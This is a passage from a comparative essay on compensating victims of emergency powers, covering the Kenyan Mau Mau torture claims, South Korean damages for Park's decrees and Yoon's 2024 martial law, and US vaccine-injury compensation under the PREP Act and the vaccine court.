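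In October 2012 McCombe ruled for the three survivors. He thought the documents could largely make up for the loss of witnesses who had died, because the governments and commanders "seem to have been meticulous record keepers". Some junior officials were still alive, but the government had not interviewed even John Cowan, the prisons officer who had devised the plan used at Hola. If the documents left real doubt, the claimants would lose, since they had to prove their case.

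McCombe also had to consider why the claimants had waited so long. They were poor farmers with little schooling, and independent Kenya had banned Mau Mau organisations until 2002 or 2003, with penalties of up to 14 years in prison, so victims could not safely meet to discuss what had happened to them. McCombe accepted that Britain was not to blame for the ban, but he gave some weight to good evidence that both governments had limited inquiries during the emergency. He did not let Ngondi's claim proceed because she had left no signed statement or medical report, nobody had authority to act for her estate, and the government had not admitted that she was tortured.

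### The settlement of June 2013

The government appealed but settled before the hearing. On 6 June 2013 Hague announced a settlement of £19.9 million, including costs, for 5,228 of Leigh Day's clients. The Independent reported that the claimants would share £13.9 million, or £2,658 each, and that the law firm would receive £6 million. Each payment was worth about $4,100 at the time, roughly a fifth of what the United States had paid each surviving internee more than twenty years earlier.

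The Kenyan lawyer Paul Muite told Inter Press Service (2013) that the negotiations had included "everybody with sufficient evidence of torture". The settlement therefore compensated victims of abuse of the emergency powers rather than people harmed by their ordinary use. It excluded a harmless person whom the authorities had locked up for five years without torture, and a family that had only lost its home in the forced move into villages.

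Britain also agreed to support a memorial in Nairobi to victims of torture in the colonial era. In *Launch of the Mau Mau Memorial in Kenya*, the high commissioner, Christian Turner, recalled that on the day of the settlement he had read Hague's statement to an audience that included many veterans.

### Whether Britain apologised

An official apology has to name a wrong, express remorse and accept responsibility for it. Hague, speaking for the government, named the wrong plainly when he said that Kenyans had suffered torture "at the hands of the colonial administration". He condemned the torture without reservation and said that the government "sincerely regrets that these abuses took place".

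Hague did not clearly accept responsibility. In the same statement he said that the government continued "to deny liability" for the colonial administration's actions. A state can apologise for a moral failure while disputing that it owes damages, but Hague never said that Britain had done wrong. He attributed the torture to the colonial administration, which government lawyers had spent four years describing as a separate body, and a bystander could have expressed the same regret. Near the end he praised the ability to "recognise error in the past", which comes closer to an apology, but he did not say whose error it was. On the definition used here, he acknowledged the torture and expressed regret but did not apologise. King Charles III also expressed regret without apologising when he visited Kenya in 2023.

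The MP Jeremy Corbyn told Hague in the Commons that it was "very strange" to offer compensation while denying liability, according to Parallel Parliament's *Mau Mau Claims (Settlement)* (2013). Such offers are normal in litigation, where defendants often pay to avoid the cost and risk of a trial, so the payment is little evidence of whether Britain thought it owed the money. The BBC's *Mau Mau torture victims to receive compensation* quoted a veterans' leader who welcomed "the beginning of reconciliation", but its correspondent called the reaction in Kenya "muted" and thought the denial of liability might be one reason.

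### The claims that failed

More than 40,000 other Kenyans brought a group action, and the court selected 25 of them as test cases. Their lawyers alleged a much wider range of wrongs than in *Mutua*, including negligence and damage to property. The judge, Mr Justice Stewart, narrowed the case before deciding any individual claim. He held that fear is not a personal injury (UK Human Rights Blog, *The Mau Mau litigation*, 2018), so he had no power to waive the time limit for people who had been terrified but not hurt.

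The claimants argued that Britain had deliberately concealed facts they needed by destroying and hiding files. The limitation period does not run during such concealment, so the argument might have removed the problem of time altogether. Stewart rejected it in May 2018, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Kimathi & ors v Foreign & Commonwealth Office [2018] EWHC 1169 (QB)* (2018), and only claims for physical assault were left.

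On 2 August 2018, after 223 days of hearings, Stewart dismissed the first test case, brought by an anonymous man who said he had ended up at Hola. The judge declined to waive the time limit and held there "cannot now be a fair trial" of the man's core allegations. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal that October (1 Crown Office Row's *Guy Mansfield QC upholds Kenya Emergency Group Litigation judgment*, 2018). The group action failed, and the High Court later dismissed a negligence claim over its failure (Inner Temple Library's *High Court dismisses negligence claim over failed group action*).

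The two cases concerned the same camps but had opposite results. Stewart (2018), in *Kimathi and Others v The Foreign and Commonwealth Office*, called the government's admissions in *Mutua* "a very important distinction". The government had conceded there that three named people were tortured, so the dispute was mainly about what London knew and controlled, and the surviving minutes were good evidence on that. In *Kimathi* it made no such admissions, so each claimant had to prove an assault from some sixty years before. The best evidence would have been records of how officials treated individual detainees, but those were the main class of papers that had been lost. McCombe had noted in 2012 that this loss mattered less once the government admitted the torture. The archive that was sufficient in *Mutua* was therefore far from sufficient in *Kimathi*, partly because the government chose not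 to make similar admissions.

*Mutua* was also a limited victory, because the three claimants had won only the right to a trial, which they might have lost. In *Kimathi* the claimants successfully opposed a separate early hearing on time limits, so Stewart ruled on the limits after hearing the evidence, whereas McCombe in *Mutua* had to predict what the evidence would be.

Stewart could not assume that 40,000 allegations were true, but a government that has publicly acknowledged torture does not have to leave every remaining case to a civil trial. In 2013 Britain could have set up an office like the American one to search the records itself. The office could have applied a lower standard of proof and paid less for weaker claims. Instead, Hague said that people were free to go to court, where the government would defend itself.

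### Victims without a vote

British ministers had little electoral reason to do more. Japanese Americans had members of Congress from their own community, such as Senator Inouye, to press for their payments. Kenyans had to rely on British politicians whose voters had nothing at stake. Some did a good deal. In 1957 Barbara Castle asked about deaths in detention, and in 1959 the Commons debated Hola. But Baring and the colonial secretary avoided a judicial inquiry that year and instead published a report mainly about how to run the camps in future. After independence, the Kenyan government treated the victims' movement as a crime for almost forty years.

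People who have no vote can still take a state to court, but they need evidence, and in Kenya the accused state had controlled most of it. Officials who burned a file in 1963 made a later claim harder to prove, and their successors could then argue that too little evidence survived for a fair trial. McCombe did not count the lost papers against the government, partly because so many others had survived. The policy on embarrassing documents covered every British territory moving towards self-government, and Hague said that the settlement set no precedent for any of the others. Someone tortured in another colony's emergency would have to bring a new claim, using whatever records officials there had kept.

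## South Korean damages for emergency decrees and martial law

People whom the South Korean government jailed in the 1970s for criticising the constitution were better placed to seek damages than the Kenyan claimants. They could vote in free elections from 1987, court records proved their convictions, and a statute let them sue the state for unlawful acts by its officials. Even so, the Supreme Court did not hold the state liable to them until August 2022. Another president declared martial law in December 2024, and 104 citizens won damages from him less than eight months later.

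### Decree No. 9

In October 1972 President Park Chung-hee, a general who had seized power in 1961, declared martial law, dissolved the National Assembly and introduced the Yushin ("revitalising") Constitution. Article 53 let him suspend rights by decree whenever he judged that national security or public order was under threat or soon might be. The courts could not review these decrees, and the Assembly could only recommend that he lift them.

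Park issued nine decrees between January 1974 and May 1975. The last, Decree No. 9, was in force the longest, until December 1979, six weeks after Park's intelligence chief shot him dead. It made it a crime, punishable by at least a year in prison, to spread "false rumours", oppose the constitution or call for its amendment, hold political meetings of students, or criticise the decree itself. According to a report in the library of the Asia Pacific Forum, a network of human rights institutions, officials could arrest, detain and search people without a judge's warrant.

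The Asia Business Daily's *Imprisoned for Violating 'Emergency Measure No. 9'* describes a typical political case. Police arrested a man named Kim in October 1977 for handing out a declaration that criticised the constitution, and he stayed in custody until August 1979. In 2007, South Korea's truth commission reviewed 589 cases under the decrees and found that nearly half concerned only critical remarks, often made over drinks or in a classroom.

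Jailing a man under Decree No. 9 for complaining about the constitution in a bar was an abuse of emergency powers, and no South Korean court now disputes that. Park had some reason to fear for the country's security, because South Vietnam had fallen two weeks before he issued the decree and North Korea was a real military threat. But jailing the man did nothing to stop an invasion, and it protected Park, whom the constitution allowed to stay in office indefinitely.

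### The decrees fall, but the state does not pay

The courts took decades to reach that view. In December 2010 the Supreme Court held that Decree No. 1, an earlier ban on criticising the constitution, was void. In 2013 the Constitutional Court struck down Nos. 1, 2 and 9, and the Supreme Court held Nos. 4 and 9 unconstitutional, according to a later judgment on LegalEngine, a legal database. Victims could then have their convictions quashed at a retrial. Kim was acquitted in May 2014.

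An acquitted person could claim a daily sum for time spent in custody without proving that anyone was at fault. Damages for the suffering itself fall under the State Compensation Act, which makes the state pay only if an official on duty broke the law intentionally or negligently and caused the harm. In October 2014 the Supreme Court rejected claims over the decree's enforcement, and in March 2015 it rejected claims over the president's decision to issue it. The full court reversed this position on 30 August 2022, in a suit by 71 former prisoners and heirs, according to Choi's *Supreme Court says state liable to compensate victims of 1975 presidential decree* (The Korea Times, 2022).

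| | 2014 and 2015 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing the decree | This was a "highly political act". The president answered for it politically to the whole nation and owed individuals no legal duty. | This was the first step in a single course of state action, which was unlawful because the decree plainly violated basic rights. |
| Arrests, prosecutions and convictions | Police, prosecutors and judges applied a decree that no court had yet struck down, so they were not at fault. | These steps turned the decree into harm to particular people, so a court should judge them together with the decision to issue it. |
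| What a victim must show | A particular official acted unlawfully and was at least negligent. | Officials, taken together, neglected an objective duty of care. |

Together, the two earlier rulings meant that the state could jail a man for almost two years under a void decree without anyone being legally responsible. Each ruling has some logic on its own, since a decree harms nobody until someone enforces it, and a policeman in 1977 could hardly have known that a court would void it 36 years later. A judgment on LegalEngine applies this reasoning to warrantless arrests.

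The full court avoided this result by assessing the officials' conduct "holistically", in The Asia Business Daily's translation, rather than one official at a time. It found that the conduct as a whole lacked legitimacy. The judges reasoned that if victims had to identify one culpable official, the state would be hardest to sue when the most officials had taken part. This is a good reason, and it applies well beyond South Korea, since most emergency measures harm people through a long chain of officials, each following an order.

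The statute still requires fault. The Constitutional Court upheld that requirement by five votes to three in 2020, in a case brought by decree victims, The Asia Business Daily reported. The requirement is hard to apply because it is not obvious what a careful policeman should have done in 1977, when he too could have been imprisoned for criticising the decree. In the 2022 ruling, the fault seems to lie with the state as an organisation more than with the people who worked for it. One of the judges took this view in a separate opinion, arguing that the state should be liable for its own failure.

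The chair of the National Human Rights Commission called the ruling "the beginning of substantial relief measures", as Cho reported in *Human Rights Commission "Welcomes Supreme Court Ruling"*. The ruling came too late for many people, because some victims had died and the precedent did not automatically reopen cases that others had already lost.

Some former activists had also accepted money under an earlier law for people who had suffered in the democracy movement. The law treated acceptance as a court settlement with the state, so judges dismissed their later suits. The Asia Business Daily's *Supreme Court* explains that the Constitutional Court ruled against this provision in August 2018, after which victims could also claim damages. The South Korean victims had signed away claims that later proved valid, whereas most American internees gave up little of value by accepting a similar release.

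### The martial law of December 2024

At about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television, accusing the opposition of working against the state. A military decree banned all political activity, including that of the National Assembly, and put the media under army control. Soldiers broke into the Assembly building, but 190 members got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. The current constitution requires a president to obey such a vote. Yoon lifted martial law about six hours after declaring it.

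A group of citizens sued Yoon a week later. On 25 July 2025 Judge Lee Seong-bok of the Seoul Central District Court ordered Yoon to pay each of the 104 plaintiffs 100,000 won (about $72), the full amount they had asked for. The constitution allows martial law only in war or a comparable national emergency. Financial News' *Martial Law Caused Fear, Anxiety, and Shame to the People* (2025) quotes the judge's finding that there had been no sign of either, and that people were "living their daily lives as usual". Yoon had also not notified the Assembly, which the law required him to do.

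The judge held Yoon personally liable under Article 750 of the Civil Act rather than using the State Compensation Act. Article 750 requires anyone who unlawfully injures another person, intentionally or negligently, to pay for the damage. Yoon had acted intentionally, so he owed the money, not the taxpayer. Under Canada's compensation clause, by contrast, the state pays, and officials are protected if they acted in good faith. Making Yoon pay is fairer to taxpayers, but no former president could afford to compensate large numbers of people.

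The plaintiffs did not have to show that soldiers had detained or hurt them, or that they had been near the Assembly. The judge thought it clear from common experience that citizens who watched the events had suffered mental pain, which he described as fear, anxiety, frustration and shame, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Court Orders Former President Yoon to Pay 100,000 Won Each*. Courts generally expect medical or psychological records as proof of mental harm, Financial News noted, but he required none. He inferred the harm from how serious the illegality was and how the decree had bound the whole population.

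That inference is the weakest part of the judgment. Many South Koreans were frightened that night, and some remembered earlier martial law, but others slept through it and a few approved. If the same reasoning gave everyone in the country a claim, Yoon would owe more than 5 trillion won, or about $3.7 billion. Courts had earlier rejected a similar suit by more than 4,000 citizens over the corruption scandal that brought down President Park Geun-hye in 2017. Sending soldiers into parliament threatens the public more directly than corruption does, but a higher court could still reasonably want more evidence of what each plaintiff had suffered.

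### Appeals and further suits

Yoon appealed within days (The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Appeals Ruling Ordering 100,000 Won Compensation to Citizens* (2025)). The plaintiffs could have collected the damages immediately, but in August 2025 the court suspended enforcement until the appeal verdict, on condition that Yoon deposit 100,000 won for each of them (Financial News' *Court Conditionally Suspends Enforcement of Damages for Yoon* (2025)). The deposit totaled 10.4 million won, about $7,500. It is unclear whether an appeal court has ruled.

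The judgment encouraged many more people to sue. On 18 August 2025 a lawyer filed a claim for 12,225 people against Yoon and his wife, Kim Keon Hee, again for 100,000 won each, according to Bernama's *12,000 Citizens Seek Compensation From Ex-Presidential Couple Over Martial Law* (2025). Four organisations had already sued Yoon and his defence minister in May over losses to small businesses. These losses are easier to measure than shame, but the owners would have to show that martial law caused them.

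Other citizens had less success under the same law. Lawyers in Gwangju filed suit for 23 people on 18 December 2024, eight days after the Seoul group, but The Asia Business Daily reported that their court had still not set a hearing date when the Seoul judgment came out. In November 2026 another court rejected a claim against Yoon's party by 46 citizens, who said its leader in the Assembly had obstructed the vote to lift martial law by moving a party meeting. The judges found too little evidence of his intent or the party's responsibility, according to Seoul Shinmun's *추경호, 계엄 해제 방해 입증 부족* (2026).

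The criminal courts have meanwhile confirmed much of what the Seoul judge said about illegality. In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection (Connor, 2026, *South Korean court hands life sentence to ex-president Yoon*). An appeal ruling is due on 26 January 2027. Yoon still says he declared martial law to alert the public to the opposition's abuses (Hong, 2026, *그날 이후 '법정의 시간', 어디까지 왔나*). Even if that is true, it is not a military emergency. On 19 November 2026 the Supreme Court held for the first time that the martial law amounted to insurrection, although it overturned the former prime minister's conviction and sent his case back.

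On 4 December 2026 an appeal court reduced Yoon's sentence from 30 years to 23 in a separate case over drones sent to Pyongyang. Prosecutors had accused him of using the flights to create a pretext for martial law (Lee Yoon-seok (2026), in *12·3 비상계엄 선포부터 尹 '일반이적' 2심 선고까지*). These rulings should help later plaintiffs prove that Yoon acted unlawfully, but not that they suffered an injury.

### Why one group waited so much longer

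The Supreme Court recognised the decree victims' claims 47 years after Decree No. 9, while citizens who sued over the 2024 martial law declaration received a first judgment in under eight months. The difference is very large, even though a first judgment is not final and a claim over six hours of fear is simpler to judge than one over two years in prison.

The text of the liability laws explains little of this, because South Korea already had those laws in the 1970s. The State Compensation Act dates from 1951, and the Civil Act took effect in 1960. In theory Kim could have sued from his cell in 1977, but he would have had to ask Park's judges to review a decree that the constitution put beyond review. The decree also made criticising it a crime.

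Damages came slowly under democracy too. South Koreans freely elected a president in December 1987, but the ruling that helped the decree victims came almost 35 years later, in 2022. The Supreme Court had refused damages in 2015, while Park Geun-hye, Park Chung-hee's daughter, was president. Internal court documents that emerged in 2018 listed rulings on the decrees as examples of the court's cooperation with her office. This raises the suspicion of political influence, but the list dates from after the rulings, so it does not show why the judges decided as they did. The political explanation also has limits, because the court reversed itself three months into the presidency of Yoon, a conservative.

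Changes in how judges interpreted the law probably helped citizens seeking damages over the 2024 declaration of martial law. Under the 2015 reasoning, Yoon could have argued that the declaration was a highly political act for which he owed individuals nothing. By 2024, victims of the emergency decrees had already persuaded the courts to reject that argument.

The failure of the martial law mattered more, I think the comparison with 1980 suggests, because the same liability laws applied then.

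In May 1980 General Chun Doo-hwan extended martial law to the whole country, and his soldiers killed large numbers of protesters in Gwangju. He stayed in power until 1988. In January 2026 the Supreme Court revived distress claims by 33 plaintiffs from bereaved Gwangju families, Financial News reported. In June it held that the time limit for such claims had not expired, because suing had been "practically impossible" before an earlier constitutional ruling (The Asia Business Daily's *Supreme Court*).

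In another case arising from events in 1980, an appeal court raised the damages for an unlawfully detained person, identified only as A, from 42.5 million to 65 million won. Seoul Shinmun's *신군부 계엄 불법구금 피해자 위자료 4250만→6500만원* (2026) reports the court's view that judges must allow for the difficulty of proving what a state did in secret. The Kenyans in *Kimathi* received no such allowance. A's award is 650 times what each citizen won from Yoon, but it came 46 years after the detention.

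Yoon had no time to hide what he had done. Television had shown the soldiers at the Assembly, the Constitutional Court had removed him from office in April 2025, and the opposition had won the presidency in June. The July judgment drew on the Constitutional Court's findings. If the Assembly's vote had failed, the plaintiffs would have been suing a sitting president who commanded the army, and probably no court would have heard their case within a year.

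All these claims also depended on showing that the state or its president had acted unlawfully. If North Korea attacked and a president lawfully declared martial law, a harmless person whom soldiers detained in good faith would have no claim under either statute. The law that compensates acquitted defendants would help only if the state had treated the detainee as a criminal suspect. South Korea's Martial Law Act does require compensation for property that the army destroys out of military necessity, except in combat. Someone could therefore claim the value of a barn that soldiers burned for that reason, but might get nothing for being detained by mistake.

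## Compensation for harm from countermeasures in US health emergencies

An American seriously injured by an emergency vaccine can apply for federal compensation without showing that anyone acted unlawfully, unlike a South Korean detained in good faith under lawful martial law. Congress provided for this compensation in 2005, for vaccines and drugs that it expected to help far more people than they harmed. By June 2026 people had filed 14,760 claims, nearly all over COVID-19, and the government had paid 90. An older programme for routine vaccines has accepted about half of the claims it has decided.

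### The swine flu programme of 1976

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a strain of flu that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers, who would not supply it without insurance. To secure the supply, Congress in August made the federal government the only defendant in lawsuits over vaccine injuries. The government could then recover its costs from a negligent company.

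More than 40 million people were vaccinated against a pandemic that never came. The government stopped the campaign in December, after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Researchers later estimated that the vaccine caused about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

At first, claimants had to show negligence or some other ground of liability. In 1978, two years after the harm, the government adopted no-fault compensation for one disease, agreeing to pay anyone who could show that the vaccine had given them Guillain-Barré syndrome. About 4,000 people filed claims, and the government paid roughly $90 million, in many cases after years of litigation.

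### What the PREP Act takes away

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act (PREP Act) of December 2005 went much further in protecting manufacturers. According to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organisation KFF, Congress feared that the risk of lawsuits would deter companies from making products to respond to a bioterrorist attack or a flu pandemic.

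The Act, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 247d–6d*, lets the health secretary issue a declaration when a disease or other threat is an emergency or might credibly become one. The declaration recommends particular countermeasures, such as vaccines, drugs or devices, and gives immunity from lawsuits to the people and companies that make, distribute or administer them. The immunity covers every kind of loss, from death to business interruption. Courts may not review the declaration, and the secretary cannot amend it to narrow the immunity retroactively.

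A PREP Act declaration is separate from the declaration of a public health emergency and can long outlast it. The PREP Act declaration for COVID-19 took effect on 4 February 2020, ten months before the first Americans outside trials received a vaccine, and runs until the end of 2029.

The only exception to the immunity is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. A plaintiff must show by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant intentionally pursued a wrongful purpose, knew there was no justification, and disregarded an obvious risk so great that the harm would very probably outweigh any benefit. If federal drug law regulates the manufacturer's conduct, the plaintiff cannot win unless the government has already taken enforcement action over that conduct and obtained a penalty or other remedy.

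The declaration removed people's right to sue over these products whether or not they agreed, although the federal government did not force most people to take them. As in South Africa's amnesty, they were promised a substitute, in this case the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP).

### How a claim works

In a hypothetical case, a 24-year-old man develops myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, a few days after a COVID-19 vaccination. He spends two nights in hospital and misses eight days of work without pay. He earns $45,000 a year and has no dependants.

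He applies to the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the part of the health department that runs the programme. Under the regulations in eCFR's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program* (2010), he must file within one year of the injection, regardless of when symptoms begin. Someone who first falls ill in the thirteenth month has therefore already missed the deadline.

He must also have his doctors send all his medical records from the year before the vaccination onward. If anything is missing, he has 60 days to supply it or explain why he cannot. The programme does not pay for a lawyer.

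HRSA staff check the deadline and the paperwork. A doctor or nurse then reviews the medical evidence, and a second reviewer checks the recommendation. The agency's lawyers and the programme's managers review it next, and the managers make the decision. There is no hearing. The injury has to be serious, which usually means it warranted a hospital stay or caused a significant loss of function.

The claimant must then show, with "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence", that the vaccine directly caused the injury. Falling ill soon after vaccination is not enough. The Act requires the secretary to publish tables of injuries that reviewers will presume a product caused if symptoms began within a set time. HRSA has tables for pandemic flu and smallpox products, but had none for COVID-19 as of mid-2026.

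If he succeeds, the programme pays only what nobody else is obliged to pay, and it pays nothing for pain or fear. Say his insurer covered all but $3,000 of the hospital bill. He can claim the $3,000, because there is no cap on medical costs. For lost income, the rules deduct five days from any absence shorter than ten, which leaves him three. The programme replaces two-thirds of gross pay for someone without dependants, so he gets about $350 for those days and $3,350 in all.

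A claimant with dependants gets 75 per cent of lost pay, and no claimant can get more than $50,000 a year for lost pay. When a countermeasure kills someone, the survivors can usually claim the same lump sum the government pays for a police officer or firefighter killed on duty.

A claimant who loses has 60 days to ask for reconsideration but cannot submit new evidence. A panel from outside the programme reviews the file and advises a senior HRSA official, whose decision is final. No court may review it. By July 2024 these panels had examined 392 decisions and sent three back for a medical review, according to *Medical Countermeasures Injury Compensation*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

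The Act sets one time limit for the agency. If HRSA has not decided a claim within 240 days, the claimant may sue, but only for wilful misconduct, which hardly any injured person could prove. The government therefore faces almost no consequences for missing the limit. GAO found that claims needing a medical review had taken 24 months on average.

Compensation depends on funding from Congress. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 247d–6e* sets up a fund for "timely, uniform, and adequate compensation", but requires the secretary to pay only "after amounts have by law been provided". The compensation programme received its first direct appropriation in the 2022 fiscal year. Before then, it relied on money that the health department could choose to transfer from other budgets. It had four staff when the pandemic began. Under Canada's Emergencies Act, by contrast, compensation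 comes from the government's main account and claimants can appeal to a judge.

### What the programme has paid

The counts in HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) run to 1 June 2026:

| | All claims | COVID-19 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 14,760 | 14,152 |
| Decided | 8,004 | 7,407 |
| Denied: missed the deadline | 2,673 | 2,633 |
| Denied: medical records missing | 3,081 | 2,944 |
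| Denied: product not covered or not specified | 419 | 264 |
| Denied: proof insufficient or no covered injury | 1,682 | 1,457 |
| Eligible | 149 | 109 |
| Paid so far | 90 | 60 |

HRSA has found 1.9 per cent of decided claims eligible for compensation and has paid 1.1 per cent of decided claims. For COVID-19 products, the shares are 1.5 and 0.8 per cent. Another 6,756 claims were still undecided. HRSA decided about 4,500 claims in the two years to June 2026, so clearing the backlog at that pace would take roughly three years.

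Claimants did somewhat better if their claims reached a medical decision. HRSA made medical decisions in 1,831 cases and accepted 149, or about 8 per cent. Far more claims failed earlier, and 72 per cent of all decisions were denials for lateness or missing records.

Fourteen of the 149 eligible claimants received nothing because they had no losses that the programme covers, even though the government accepted that a product it had recommended had seriously injured them.

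KFF counted 81 payments by March 2026, totaling just over $13 million. Three people received about $10 million of that, including $5.9 million for a rare clotting disorder after a COVID-19 vaccination. Three-quarters of the payments were under $10,000. In HRSA's (2025) list of individual payments, the smallest is $30.93, for Guillain-Barré syndrome, and the median of the 30 COVID-19 payments is about $4,200. These sums make sense if health insurance had already paid most of the bills, but they are very small for an illness that put someone in hospital.

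### The vaccine court

Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP) in 1986 to keep manufacturers in the vaccine market. Lawsuits over childhood vaccines, especially the whooping cough vaccine, had already driven some out. The law also limited lawsuits, but it gave injured people much more in return.

The money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease it protects against. The tax goes into a trust fund, which held $4.66 billion in September 2025. In that fiscal year, the fund earned more from interest than from the tax.

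A claimant files a petition in the US Court of Federal Claims, normally within three years of the first symptom. One of eight special masters, who work much like judges, decides the case. If the injury is on the programme's table and began within the listed time, the special master usually presumes that the vaccine caused it. For any other injury, the claimant has to show that the vaccine more likely than not caused it. No claimant has to prove negligence. The programme usually pays the claimant's lawyer, even if the claim fails. An award can include up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The loser can appeal to higher courts.

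By August 2026 the court had decided 26,670 petitions and found 13,310 of them compensable, according to HRSA (2026). Total payments had reached about $5.6 billion. The success rate was higher between June 2024 and November 2025, when 1,452 of the 1,713 petitions decided, or 85 per cent, were compensated, according to *Report from the Department of Justice* (Pearlman, 2025).

The gap between 50 per cent and 1.9 per cent is partly misleading. In 691 of those 1,452 recent cases, the government settled without conceding the claim, so the payment does not establish that a vaccine caused the injury. Many newer petitions concern shoulder injuries from the needle, which are comparatively easy to prove and were added to the table in 2017. Lawyers also have a reason to turn away hopeless cases, whereas anyone can send a form to the CICP. But even the CICP's 8 per cent success rate at the medical stage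 is far below the vaccine court's, and screening by lawyers is itself a benefit to claimants of a programme that pays legal fees.

### Supply, speed and coincidence

Defenders of the PREP Act have a strong argument about supply. In 1976 manufacturers held back the vaccine until Congress acted, but in 2020 the immunity was in place before any COVID-19 vaccine existed, so nobody had to wait for a new law. Companies might have gone ahead without it, since governments were also promising to buy huge quantities.

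This argument supports the immunity but not the terms of compensation, because a manufacturer is equally protected from lawsuits whether the government pays 2 per cent of claimants or 50 per cent.

The second defence is that officials can decide claims faster and more cheaply than a court. The CICP might have managed this in a small emergency. GAO reports that it received 491 claims in its first decade and then 13,333 related to COVID-19 by June 2024. HRSA hired 32 people in the 2022 fiscal year and went from 91 decisions that year to 1,924 in the first ten months of the 2024 fiscal year. Sweden had a similar surge in claims but had already signed contracts for extra medical reviewers, and a Swedish official told GAO that the average decision time did not get worse.

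The third defence, that true injuries are rare and coincidences common, deserves more weight. If a nerve disease strikes 10 in every 100,000 people each year and 200 million people are vaccinated, about 2,300 of them will develop the disease by chance within six weeks of the injection. If the vaccine causes another 230 cases, only one patient in eleven is ill because of it. A programme that paid on timing alone would mostly compensate people whom the vaccine had not hurt, and would encourage the public to think the vaccine far more dangerous than it was.

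But the vaccine court's ordinary test would also reject those claims, because one chance in eleven is well short of "more likely than not". The CICP's stricter standard makes a difference when a product probably did cause an injury but researchers have not yet produced compelling evidence. This is most likely with a new product, which is what people receive in an emergency. HRSA officials told GAO that the evidence on COVID-19 products was thin at first. Under the CICP's standard, someone who took a vaccine early and was probably injured by it can therefore be denied compensation because the științific evidence is not yet strong enough.

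KFF calculates that 0.14 claims per million COVID-19 vaccine doses have been eligible for compensation. Serious injuries were certainly rare, but this figure does not show how safe the vaccines are, because it counts only accepted claims. It leaves out people who filed late, gave up on the paperwork or are still waiting for a decision.

The one-year deadline is hard to defend. Canada and Singapore allow three years for COVID-19 vaccine claims, Switzerland five and Sweden ten. A short deadline keeps evidence fresh, but medical records last longer than a year.

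### Proposed reforms

HRSA began work on a COVID-19 injury table in February 2022 and planned to propose one in November 2024. CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program* reported in July 2026 that the health department had a new target of November 2026, with public comments until January 2027. It is unclear whether the department met that target.

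An injury table could also help people who have no pending claim. Under the regulations, someone with a newly listed injury has a year from the table's effective date to file, even if HRSA has already denied their claim or they never made one. If the table included myocarditis, many people who missed the original deadline could file.

The secretary responsible for the table, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has called the COVID-19 vaccine the deadliest ever made. The law allows only injuries with compelling scientific support onto the table, but it bars all courts from reviewing the secretary's decisions, so nobody could sue if a secretary left out a well-established injury or added a baseless one. KFF reports similar worries about the VICP, where campaigners linked to Kennedy want to add as many as 300 conditions. Adding a common condition such as autism, which scientists have not found vaccines to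 cause, could bankrupt the trust fund.

Other proposals require legislation. The Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act would have moved COVID-19 vaccines into the VICP, appointed more special masters and raised the payment limits with inflation. Another proposal would replace the CICP with a pandemic compensation system that is funded in advance and starts automatically when an emergency begins. Neither had advanced by May 2026.

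### Why one promise was worth more

Both programmes pay without proof of fault, so this cannot explain the difference between them. A longer deadline and paid lawyers would probably have helped the largest number of CICP claimants. HRSA rejected 5,754 claims for lateness or missing records. If those claims had succeeded at the 8 per cent rate of claims that reached a medical decision, about 470 more people would have qualified, three times the number who did. The true number may well be lower, because people with weak claims are more likely to give up on the paperwork.

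A dedicated fund and an independent court matter most when a government has lost interest in paying. Claimants in the vaccine court can appeal decisions, and their compensation does not depend on Congress approving funds each year. The swine flu claimants had to wait for the government to drop the issue of negligence, but they too could take their cases to a judge.

In 2005, Congress made manufacturers' immunity for emergency products start with the health secretary's declaration and prevented any later secretary from withdrawing it retroactively. Compensation for people injured by those products had to wait for Congress to provide money and for the health department to hire staff. Congress could have given injured people the same protection, since it already had the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP) to copy.

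## What the cases share and where they differ

An American with a vaccine injury could wait two years for the government to decide a claim, which is quick compared with the other cases. Canada and South Korea each have two rows in this table because each had an old emergency whose victims waited decades and a recent one that reached the courts much sooner.

| Case | Years from harm to first payment | Who established the facts | Did the state admit a wrong? | Sum per person | Who got nothing | Change meant to prevent a repeat |
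|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, internment from 1942 | 48 (about 8 for some lost property) | A commission created by Congress | Yes, and Congress apologised | $20,000 ($5,000 for many Japanese Latin Americans) | Families of internees who died before August 1988; German and Italian internees | 1971 ban on detaining citizens without an act of Congress; education fund |
| Canada, removal from 1942 | 46 or 47 (fewer for some lost property) | A judge, for property only; campaigners for the rest | Yes, and the prime minister apologised | C$21,000 | Families of people who had already died | Emergencies Act of 1988, including a ban on detention by race |
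| Canada, protests of 2022 | No known payment | A judge's inquiry and the courts | No, and the government is appealing | None known | Apparently everyone so far | None yet |
| South Africa, emergencies of 1985–90 | 13 to 18 for the main grant | A truth commission | Yes, by the previous regime | 30,000 rand (about $4,000) | Victims whom the commission had not registered | Constitution of 1996: courts can review an emergency, and no emergency law may indemnify unlawful acts |
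| Kenya, emergency of 1952–60 | 53 to 61 | Historians and lawyers, largely from colonial files | It admitted torture and expressed regret but denied liability | About £2,700 ($4,100) | Detainees without evidence of torture; some 40,000 later claimants | None, though Britain supported a memorial |
| South Korea, decrees of 1974–75 | About 47 to the main ruling on damages (some smaller payments earlier) | A truth commission and the courts | The courts ruled that it had acted unlawfully | Varies by case | Many people who had already lost their suits | Later constitutions dropped unreviewable decrees |
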